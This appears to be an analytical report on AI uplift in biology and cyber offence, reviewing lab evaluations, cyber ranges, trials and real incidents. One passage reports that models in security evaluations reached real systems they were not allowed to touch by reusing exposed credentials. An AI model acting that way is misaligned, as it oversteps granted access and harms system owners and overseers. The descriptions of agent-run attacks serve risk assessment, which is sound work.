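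With a panel that small, the absence of a 4 is not very reassuring. Suppose that one specialist in ten would find the model's help comparable to a world-leading expert's, perhaps because it happens to be strong in that person's subject. The chance that a panel of ten contains no such specialist is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The reviewers also thought the RNA test might understate the model's ability because the model had too few resources. Its one million tokens cost about $50 at the public price, whereas the reviewers estimated that a research scientist in the field is paid $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. A real attacker would not have to stop at a million tokens, so the complaint is fair if the aim is to estimate risk. But people would presumably improve with more time too, so raising only the model's budget would show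 the model's best performance but not whether it beats specialists at their best.

The reviewers' most serious criticism was the lack of independent checks. Outside organisations contributed to the biological evaluations. Frontier Design Group took part in the planning exercise, and Dyno scored the RNA designs. But Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of its overall conclusion about biology, although it obtained outside assessments of some other risks. The reviewers wanted a third party to see the unpublished data and ask follow-up questions. This would be especially useful because the decision depends on expert impressions, which outsiders cannot reproduce the way they could rerun test questions.

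Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the threshold's wording as well as the evidence. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both conclusions can hold only because the threshold now requires a model to replace scarce experts. Under the wording that applied until May, significant help might have been enough if the potential harm was great enough. A model below the current threshold can therefore still be useful to a capable attacker. Anthropic responded to the uncertainty in its judgment by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than its weaker models have.

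The August risk report goes further and estimates how likely a catastrophe from a new weapon is. thezvi gives the main figures. Anthropic puts the chance that a given actor makes a well-resourced attempt at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%. If it does, the chance that the weapon gets out, on purpose or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives, for one actor:

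- at the low end, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000;
- at the high end, 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500.

The overall range thezvi reports is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Each end is ten times the corresponding figure for one actor, as it would be for ten such actors.

thezvi thinks several of these numbers are too low, above all the chance of an accidental release. He also points out that the chance of success ought to depend on how much AI helps. A model that could replace a rare specialist would raise that chance, and it might also increase the number of actors worth counting. If it doubled both, the high-end estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 12. Anthropic rated the present biological risk as low but not negligible, and thezvi found this reasonable for now.

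### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided that the new model did not cross the upper threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main biological results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, another post on his blog. The results come from two larger planning exercises with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements.

A team with expertise in these viruses wrote the highest-rated report, so specialists still had some advantage. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants (13 of 16 in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.

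The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, or 7.5 times as long as the teams had. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, a less specialised model, was 8.4 working days. A competent organisation can easily spare three weeks, so only the deadline made the work impossible without Mythos 5.2. The model provided a large gain in scale, but nothing in the exercise suggests that it extended the frontier.

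Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but still tended to overestimate how new its ideas were, some of which were only minor variations on existing work. This could mislead assessors as well as users, since a panel without deep knowledge of the subject might also mistake such a variation for a discovery.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. He describes the improvements as another step in a gradual rise and doubts that Anthropic's method would detect the decisive step in advance. The published results support his complaint. The planning exercises produce feasibility scores and estimates of time saved, but none of the quoted results comes with a cutoff for crossing the threshold. Anthropic could set one beforehand, such as a feasibility score that teams without a specialist would have to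 reach.

### Language models that operate biological AI models

Mythos 5.2 also improved at designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common task in drug development. It scored 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The page gives no human score, so we can't tell how any of these models compares with a specialist.

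Scientists have traditionally used specialised biological AI models for work like this. Sandbrink expected those tools to help mainly experts because they were hard to use. A user may have to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output, which takes training in both biology and computing. Language models can now do some of this as agents, which carry out long tasks and run other software with little supervision.

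Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this blurs Sandbrink's division. An agent that can run a biological AI model for beginners increases what they can do. The same agent can also let experts generate and compare far more designs than before, and some of those designs may go beyond anything people have made.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. In Swanson and colleagues (2025), which Righetti and colleagues cite, agents built their own workflow around biological AI models and used it to design working nanobodies, small antibody fragments with medical uses. A June 2026 RAND assessment, which Frontier Model Forum cites, found that agents could already handle the first stages of selecting and operating several biological tools.

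Neither result shows how much people gain. The RAND assessment tested agents, and a novice who relies on one might still ask for the wrong thing or misread its output, as members of the public did with medical advice. The nanobodies worked, but skilled human teams also design nanobodies, so this success alone doesn't show that models extend what the best experts can do.

At least one AI result in medicine may go beyond what the best specialists could do. The Frontier Model Forum describes a biological AI model from 2025 that generated a hypothesis about how cancer cells behave that researchers had not proposed before. The hypothesis pointed to a possible route to treatment, but its novelty doesn't prove that researchers couldn't have come up with it.

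The larger effects are still expectations. Righetti and colleagues expect that experts with agents may be able to explore and improve designs much faster, and that automated laboratories may eventually let models run experiments and learn from the results. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several biological tools across a whole project "in the near future". Both forecasts plausibly extend what agents already do, but neither comes with a measurement of how much more an expert can do with an agent.

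A faster search can turn into a higher ceiling. Suppose that one design in 10,000 would produce a better enzyme for washing powder than any that exists. A team that can evaluate 100 designs has about a 1% chance of finding at least one. If an agent lets the team evaluate 10,000, the chance becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The agent adds no ideas the team didn't already have and is no better at judging any single design. It only repeats a familiar step more often. But if no real organisation could have carried out the longer search, people could not have reached the result without the agent.

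This calculation assumes that the team can recognise the better enzyme. A computer can rank thousands of candidates in a day, but the ranking is only a prediction, and testing the candidates in a laboratory is slow and expensive. According to thezvi's account, people interviewed for Anthropic's risk report estimated that language models had so far done little to shorten development in biotechnology, partly because of such physical limits. Until testing becomes much cheaper, agents will probably increase the number of designs that experts consider more than the number they can confirm.

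The physical limits also affect who benefits. An expert can quickly discard most of an agent's proposals and save laboratory time for the promising ones, but a novice has to trust the agent's judgement of which proposals are good. Anthropic's assessors found that its models are still weak at judging novelty and technical detail. Today's agents may therefore help both groups but widen the gap between them in some kinds of design work.

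The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test language models and biological tools in combination, because testing them separately wouldn't show what they can do together. Anthropic's capsid test already includes a version in which the language model can use the protein tool, and Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in that version. But the test includes no people, so it doesn't show whether a novice could use the combined system to match a specialist, or whether a specialist could use it to do something new.

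## Has AI turned unskilled people into capable hackers?

AI has begun to turn unskilled people into capable hackers. In a trial that ended in January 2026, almost nobody completed the harder hacking exercises, with or without AI. By April, AI agents could complete the same exercises from instructions that a person with no knowledge of hacking could write. In June, researchers described an attacker with apparently little skill who had used such agents to break into 14 companies. But skilled attackers use the same agents, and it is often hard to tell from a successful attack whether the attacker was skilled.

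### Tests of models working alone

Biology trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues test what people can do with a model's help, but most cyber evaluations test the model alone. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system or solve a security puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. Evaluators rate the challenges by how difficult people find them or how long experts take to solve them.

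The UK's AISI uses both kinds of grading. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* includes a rise in success on "apprentice-level" cyber tasks among its headline findings. AISI also estimates time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long it would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The newer rate multiplies the length by about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the older rate.

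Such figures don't show who becomes more capable by using the model. But a high score by a model working alone is better evidence of a gain for novices in hacking than in biology. A novice in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice by hand, whereas an agent at a computer can carry out the steps itself, read the results and try again. The novice only has to get the agent running, choose a target and notice when something has gone wrong. Few studies have measured how well novices do this.

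### A trial with chatbots and a retest with agents

The randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI is the main exception. Its 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, had eight hours to attempt three practice attacks, each covering a whole operation. Half could use leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The estimated effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 10% of those without AI completed the easiest attack. If AI raised the rate to 28%, a trial of that size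 would find a significant difference only about half the time.

Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. RAND suggests that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but helped less with the rest. The models' safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times. An attacker with a less restricted model might have gained more.

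These results soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running two newer models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process had frozen.

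Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what novices and technical users could not do with the chatbots of 2025. No novices took part in the retest, so this is an inference, but a small one because the agent needed so little from its user. The larger doubt is that the practice systems were known to be vulnerable and had nobody defending them. The researchers want future tests to include active defenders, who may also be getting better with AI's help. Their results are strong evidence that novices can now attack neglected systems, but much weaker evidence that novices can get past a competent security team.

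### Beginners and professionals in other studies

The retest used newer models and also ran them as agents. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about the effect of running models as agents. It studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. The participants could chat with several Claude models, and the researchers separately ran agents based on the same models. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points in about four hours of running time, which would have put it second among the human teams. The models could therefore solve many challenges that people failed to solve with their help, often because the people left out important details or kept following a wrong approach.

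Among participants with low hacking expertise but high AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither kind of expertise, 85% completed one challenge or none. But the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and "high" meant more than five, so the first group were not complete beginners. Everyone in the study could use AI, so the results don't show how many challenges they would have solved without it. The groups were also small, because only 22 of the 41 participants had low hacking expertise.

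*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single beginner for almost a year. She was one of the paper's two authors, an undergraduate who had never hacked but had about six years of experience running computer systems. The researchers compared her attempts at five challenges using an agent framework with reports from 29 people who had tried challenges from the same Austrian competition. She found that the agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview and a structure. The experience of one motivated person with a technical background can show that such help is possible, but not how often it would work for others. The study also lacks a proper baseline, because many in the comparison group had used AI too.

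A much larger comparison suggests that beginners gain less from AI than experts do, but it is weak evidence that AI holds beginners back. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with agents did considerably better than those without, while less skilled teams with agents did worse than those without. But Hack The Box did not assign the agents at random, and weak teams may have been more likely to turn to AI because they were struggling. The RAND trial avoided this problem and found hints of the opposite pattern.

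The clearest gain in a controlled study went to experienced people. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a client's systems by attacking them with permission. They matched the testers in pairs by experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After eight hours on a practice network, the testers with the model had an average score of 65.95, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The agent alone scored 76, so the synergy ratio proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues is slightly below 1:

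S = 65.95 ÷ 76 ≈ 0.87

By this measure the professionals added nothing, but the agent alone never got beyond the outermost part of the network. Of the testers, 13 of the 20 with the model got further, as did 3 of the 20 without it. Human experience and the model were evidently more useful together than apart on this harder part of the job. A novice with the same model might have got stuck where the agent did.

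The highest score, 158, went to a tester working without the model, while the best score with the model was 135. One exceptional person could account for that difference, but the results are consistent with the model making ordinary professionals much more productive without raising the best achievable result.

### Attacks in the real world

The best-documented case of an unskilled person gaining an ability is from June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, researchers at OALABS recovered over 1,000 sessions in which the attacker used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He often gave only vague instructions and let the agent work out the rest.

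*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) points out that the attacker also made serious mistakes of his own. These make real inexperience more likely than the vague prompts alone would, since a busy expert might also write vague instructions. The case is unusually informative because the researchers could see the attacker's side of the conversation. It doesn't establish how far he would have got without the agents, although 14 companies would be a remarkable number for someone who knew so little.

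Similar reports appeared before agents became this capable. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of published cases, lists a novice who built malicious software with AI in March 2025 and a seller of "no-code" ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It also lists two Japanese cases from early 2025 in which teenagers reportedly used programs made with AI. It rates the evidence of AI's role in both Japanese cases as weak, and the teenagers may already have been excellent programmers.

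The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a clearer example of a scale gain. Claude Code did most of the work and needed human input only at a few key moments, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and had built their own system around the model. People who can do that are not beginners, and states have been able to spy on each other's computers for decades. The model offered a way to do more of this spying with fewer people, which is the kind of gain that OpenAI's High cyber threshold describes. Nobody has compared the campaign with a similar one run by hand, so the size of the gain is unknown.

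Google's threat researchers also see criminals and state-sponsored groups using AI to automate attacks and carry out more of them. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports their view that AI extends the reach of attackers with fewer resources. But attackers with few resources may still be highly skilled. A gang of four excellent hackers, for example, may lack only staff, and an agent that does the work of forty more hackers would give them a scale gain.

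Cheaper attacks can also create new victims. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, describes the theft of data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A company whose data would sell for $2,000 is not worth attacking if the intrusion takes $10,000 of an expert's time, but it becomes worth attacking if an agent can do it for $50.

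*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) finds an early sign of this in the 2016 breach of Uber. The attackers had collected more than 100,000 working logins to other people's private code but used only two before their arrest. There were many easy targets but too few attackers with time to exploit them. AI can ease that shortage by turning novices into attackers or by making existing attackers faster, and either would endanger the owners of the unused logins.

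Several other cases would fit either a novice or an expert:

- In 2025, someone used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and demand money. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* draws the lesson that attackers now need minimal technical skill, but a seasoned criminal could have used the model just to save time.
- In June 2026, an intruder used a script that AI had apparently written, as reported in SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). Investigators recognised AI's involvement from the style of the script. The style doesn't reveal whether the intruder could have written it unaided.
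- In October 2026, a hacker reportedly used agents to break into more than 100 company websites. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) rules out a "script kiddie", an amateur who relies on other people's tools. But a sophisticated attack is no longer good evidence of a sophisticated attacker if an agent can supply the sophistication.

### When the agent does the work

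An attacker's skill matters less as agents take over more of the attack. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that AI could help at several stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists failures behind that finding, such as agents losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors.

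By November this was out of date. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system succeeded on its own, although it worked quickly rather than stealthily and left obvious traces. Whether this attack was the first depends on what counts as fully automated, since *AI Hacking Incidents* classifies 25 attacks as run by AI alone. The catalogue also shows that attackers have quickly handed more of the work to AI. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself, instead of only assisting a person, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November.

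Anthropic found similar evidence when it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic attributes the small difference to the model's ability to do highly technical work for users.

The company also gave each account a risk score. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in it (0.28 squared). This is good evidence that unskilled users now ask for many of the same things as skilled ones, but weaker evidence that they succeed as often, because the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would work.

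### What threat reports miss

A developer can report only on people it catches misusing its own models. Anthropic narrowed its sample further by choosing accounts with enough detail to analyse. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer would not appear in such a report. Security firms miss other cases, because they learn mainly about attacks that someone noticed.

This can distort the reported balance between novices and experts. Suppose 100 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use AI, and investigators catch half of the unskilled ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones, who hide better. The reports would then describe 50 unskilled attackers and 10 skilled ones, and readers might conclude that AI mostly helps novices. Reports could instead overrepresent skilled attackers if investigators concentrate on states and large criminal groups and ignore petty crime.

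Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The number of cases in *AI Hacking Incidents* more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the catalogue cautions that its totals show "what got noticed and written up". Only 57 of its 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. It grades 146 as confirmed, but the grade covers only the evidence that attackers used AI, not the evidence about their skill.

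Novices who try and fail are the least likely to appear in published cases, because a failed attack may have no victim to report it. These cases can therefore show that some unskilled people have become capable of serious attacks, but not the success rate among those who try.

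## Do models go beyond the best human hackers?

The strongest AI models can find and exploit flaws that experts had missed in well-defended software, with very little human direction. But public tests of these models rarely include elite human hackers, so it is unclear whether the models surpass them or only match their skill at much greater speed and volume.

When people call a model an "expert-level" hacker, they may mean any of four things:

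- it completes tasks that experts find hard;
- it completes them without human direction;
- it finds flaws that experts had missed;
- it devises attacks of a new kind.

Solving tasks that experts find hard, working without direction, finding flaws that experts missed and devising new kinds of attack are separate achievements, and a model can manage one without the others. A task may be hard for experts only because it is long and tedious, and a model that needs no direction may be doing routine work. A flaw that experts missed may be of a familiar type, in code that nobody had found time to read. Even a new kind of attack doesn't take a model beyond the best human hackers if they could also have devised it.

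### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of test results that it could not rule out this level of ability. It announced this the next day and committed to stricter security. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold.

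One piece of evidence is that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the official fix for each flaw.

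The scoring is generous. A model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any one of them takes control of the program. If a model succeeded in only 60% of its attempts, its chance of full credit for a given flaw would be:

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

It would then have about a 66% chance of a perfect score on all 41, so the result doesn't show that Astra succeeds every time it tries.

OpenAI worried instead about contamination, because the flaws were public and might have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. Human experts rely on memory too, but success through recall is a poor guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar software. The score supports the claim that Astra completes tasks experts find hard, though less firmly than 100% suggests. It is not evidence that Astra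 can find new flaws, because every flaw in the test was already known.

OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%, since the newer flaws may also be harder. The two scores may also use different scales, because the public test gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of how often the model took full control.

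During this second test, Astra also found two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and used them in its attacks. This supports the claim that it finds flaws experts had missed, but it doesn't show that experts could not have found them, because human researchers regularly discover new flaws in browsers too.

### Attacks on hardened software

OpenAI tested Astra's independence more directly by asking it to break into two widely used, hardened products: a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

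Astra found several unknown flaws in each product and built a working attack on both. The operating system took 12 hours and the browser took 29. The experts then realised that the browser version under attack lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

Of all OpenAI's evidence, these results come closest to supporting three of the claims together. The targets were hard, the model chose its own line of research, and the flaws were new. The one human contribution came from the experts, who noticed the missing protections and gave Astra a second instruction. Outsiders cannot judge whether the attacks were of a new kind, because OpenAI has withheld the details while the makers fix the flaws.

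A short running time also doesn't by itself imply greater skill than a human researcher's, because many assistants may have been working in parallel. If 64 assistants ran throughout the 41 hours on the browser, they would have done about 2,600 hours of work, more than a person does in a year of 40-hour weeks. Astra may have used far fewer assistants.

An outside test had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation that Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked on with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered zero-day vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices.

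| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the easy challenges than on any other group except the elite one. Predicted difficulty was evidently a poor guide to how well the models did. A model's success at tasks labelled "hard" or "expert" may therefore be weaker evidence of how it ranks against people than the label suggests.

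Neither model solved any of the seven elite challenges. That is a small sample, and a model able to solve 30% of such challenges would still have about an 8% chance of failing all seven. But Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own results.

Differences between the tests may explain much of this. OpenAI gave Astra many assistants and let it work for more than a day, and Irregular may have given it fewer resources. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". In one of the successful browser attacks in Irregular's tests, for example, an important protection was switched off, so the attack would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser. OpenAI's experts made Astra repeat its attack on the official release. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra can defeat strong defences with enough time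 and computing power but cannot yet do so routinely.

### Which condition did Astra meet?

One condition for a Critical rating concerns zero-day vulnerabilities in many hardened systems, and the other concerns new attack strategies. OpenAI did not name a condition when it announced the rating. But its plain-language explanation closely follows the zero-day condition, and its experts designed the browser and operating system tests to assess the ability that condition describes.

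The evidence fits this condition well, apart from the word "many". OpenAI described two successful attacks on hardened products. In another OpenAI test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software resembling those in the company's internal systems, compared with 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI notes that it does not depend on this software alone for security, so these successes do not count as ten more hardened critical systems. Irregular's findings add real products but no fully hardened ones. Whether this amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgement, and a cautious developer has good reason to answer yes while there are still few examples.

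OpenAI published less evidence for the condition about new strategies. On CyScenarioBench, which tests models on attacks with many stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. This shows that it could plan, adapt and recover from mistakes over a long operation, but a model can do that with familiar methods, and new ones don't earn a higher score on the test.

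### Anthropic's models and the government's ranges

The UK's AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. Security professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, which provides a rough human baseline.

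In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The full range takes a professional about 20 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many professionals would succeed or how well the best would do. The network was also weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a route through it.

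*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain the apparent doubling, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. A clearer advance was the newer version's completion, in 3 of 10 attempts, of Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that every earlier model had failed to complete.

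AISI also tests models on separate expert-level hacking puzzles. Press reports differ slightly on Mythos Preview's score. Blockport gives 73%, while gentic.news gives 68.6%, compared with 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The reports may refer to different sets of puzzles. On either figure, the two models were close in the spring. Neither report gives a score for human experts on the same puzzles.

Anthropic's later models have continued to improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3%. The failure rate on CVE Rediscovery fell by about half. As its name suggests, that test covers flaws that people have already catalogued, so even a perfect score would not show that the model finds flaws experts miss. Anthropic lists no human scores for either test. It lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber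 on CyScenarioBench, but the two companies' models faced different tasks, so the gap doesn't establish which company is ahead.

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help.

| Range | Planted route | Time professionals need | Models that solved it |
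|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | About 20 hours | Mythos Preview (3 of 10 runs, later 6 of 10); GPT-5.5 (2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report) |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Not reported | Newer Mythos Preview (3 of 10) |
| Zero Energy | No | Not reported | GPT-6 Astra (11 of 11); GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12) |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that it was reliable on this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

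AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to break into it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage was therefore wrong to claim that the model had done in five hours what took people five months.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates. The lack of defenders matters most for a comparison with elite hackers, who have to avoid being noticed as well as get in. In Irregular's tests, Astra did about as well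 on evasion tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average success rate of 52% against 51%.

Other features of the test may have hidden some of the models' ability. Thesis9 quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't show what an elite hacker could do with a model's help.

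### Were the attacks new?

Zero Energy comes closer than the earlier tests to showing that models devise new attacks. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's condition about new strategies requires this, so there is now public evidence for both of the threshold's conditions.

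But AISI was comparing these models with earlier models. A human specialist who faced an unfamiliar, well-defended network would also form hypotheses and build tools. The attacks were new in the sense that the models worked them out themselves instead of following a known recipe. That doesn't show whether the attacks would surprise the best people in the field. A panel of those people would need to study them to find out.

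Models have often broken into real systems without using new techniques. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems they were not supposed to touch. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). These incidents are good evidence that models can act without direction, but not that they surpass human attackers.

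On 17 November, OpenAI also gave the Critical rating to a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the cyber threshold. If a cheaper model can do this work, each attack costs less and many more people can afford to run the model at scale. This would be important even if neither model were better than the best human hackers.

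### Better, or only faster?

The clearest evidence so far concerns speed and volume. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's main figures. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and developed working attacks for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same supporting software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

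A skilled person could probably have written many of those 948 attacks, given enough time, but few organisations have enough skilled people to write all of them. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, $100,000 would pay for about 600 attempts on similar networks, and the attempts could all run at once. A human team that needed a week per attempt would take more than eleven years to make that many.

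Most of these results are gains in scale under the test that separates such gains from frontier-extending ones. The best practitioners could plausibly have found a way into a single browser, operating system or small network with the time and money that a government might give them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also emphasises gains in scale in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which judges it highly likely that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them operate at greater scale.

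The argument that models surpass the best experts rests on flaws like the 81 in Firefox. Many capable people had studied that browser for years without finding them, so perhaps no realistic amount of human effort would have revealed them. Or perhaps a good researcher could have found each flaw by looking in the right place, but there were too few researchers to look everywhere. A list of discoveries, however long, cannot show which explanation is right.

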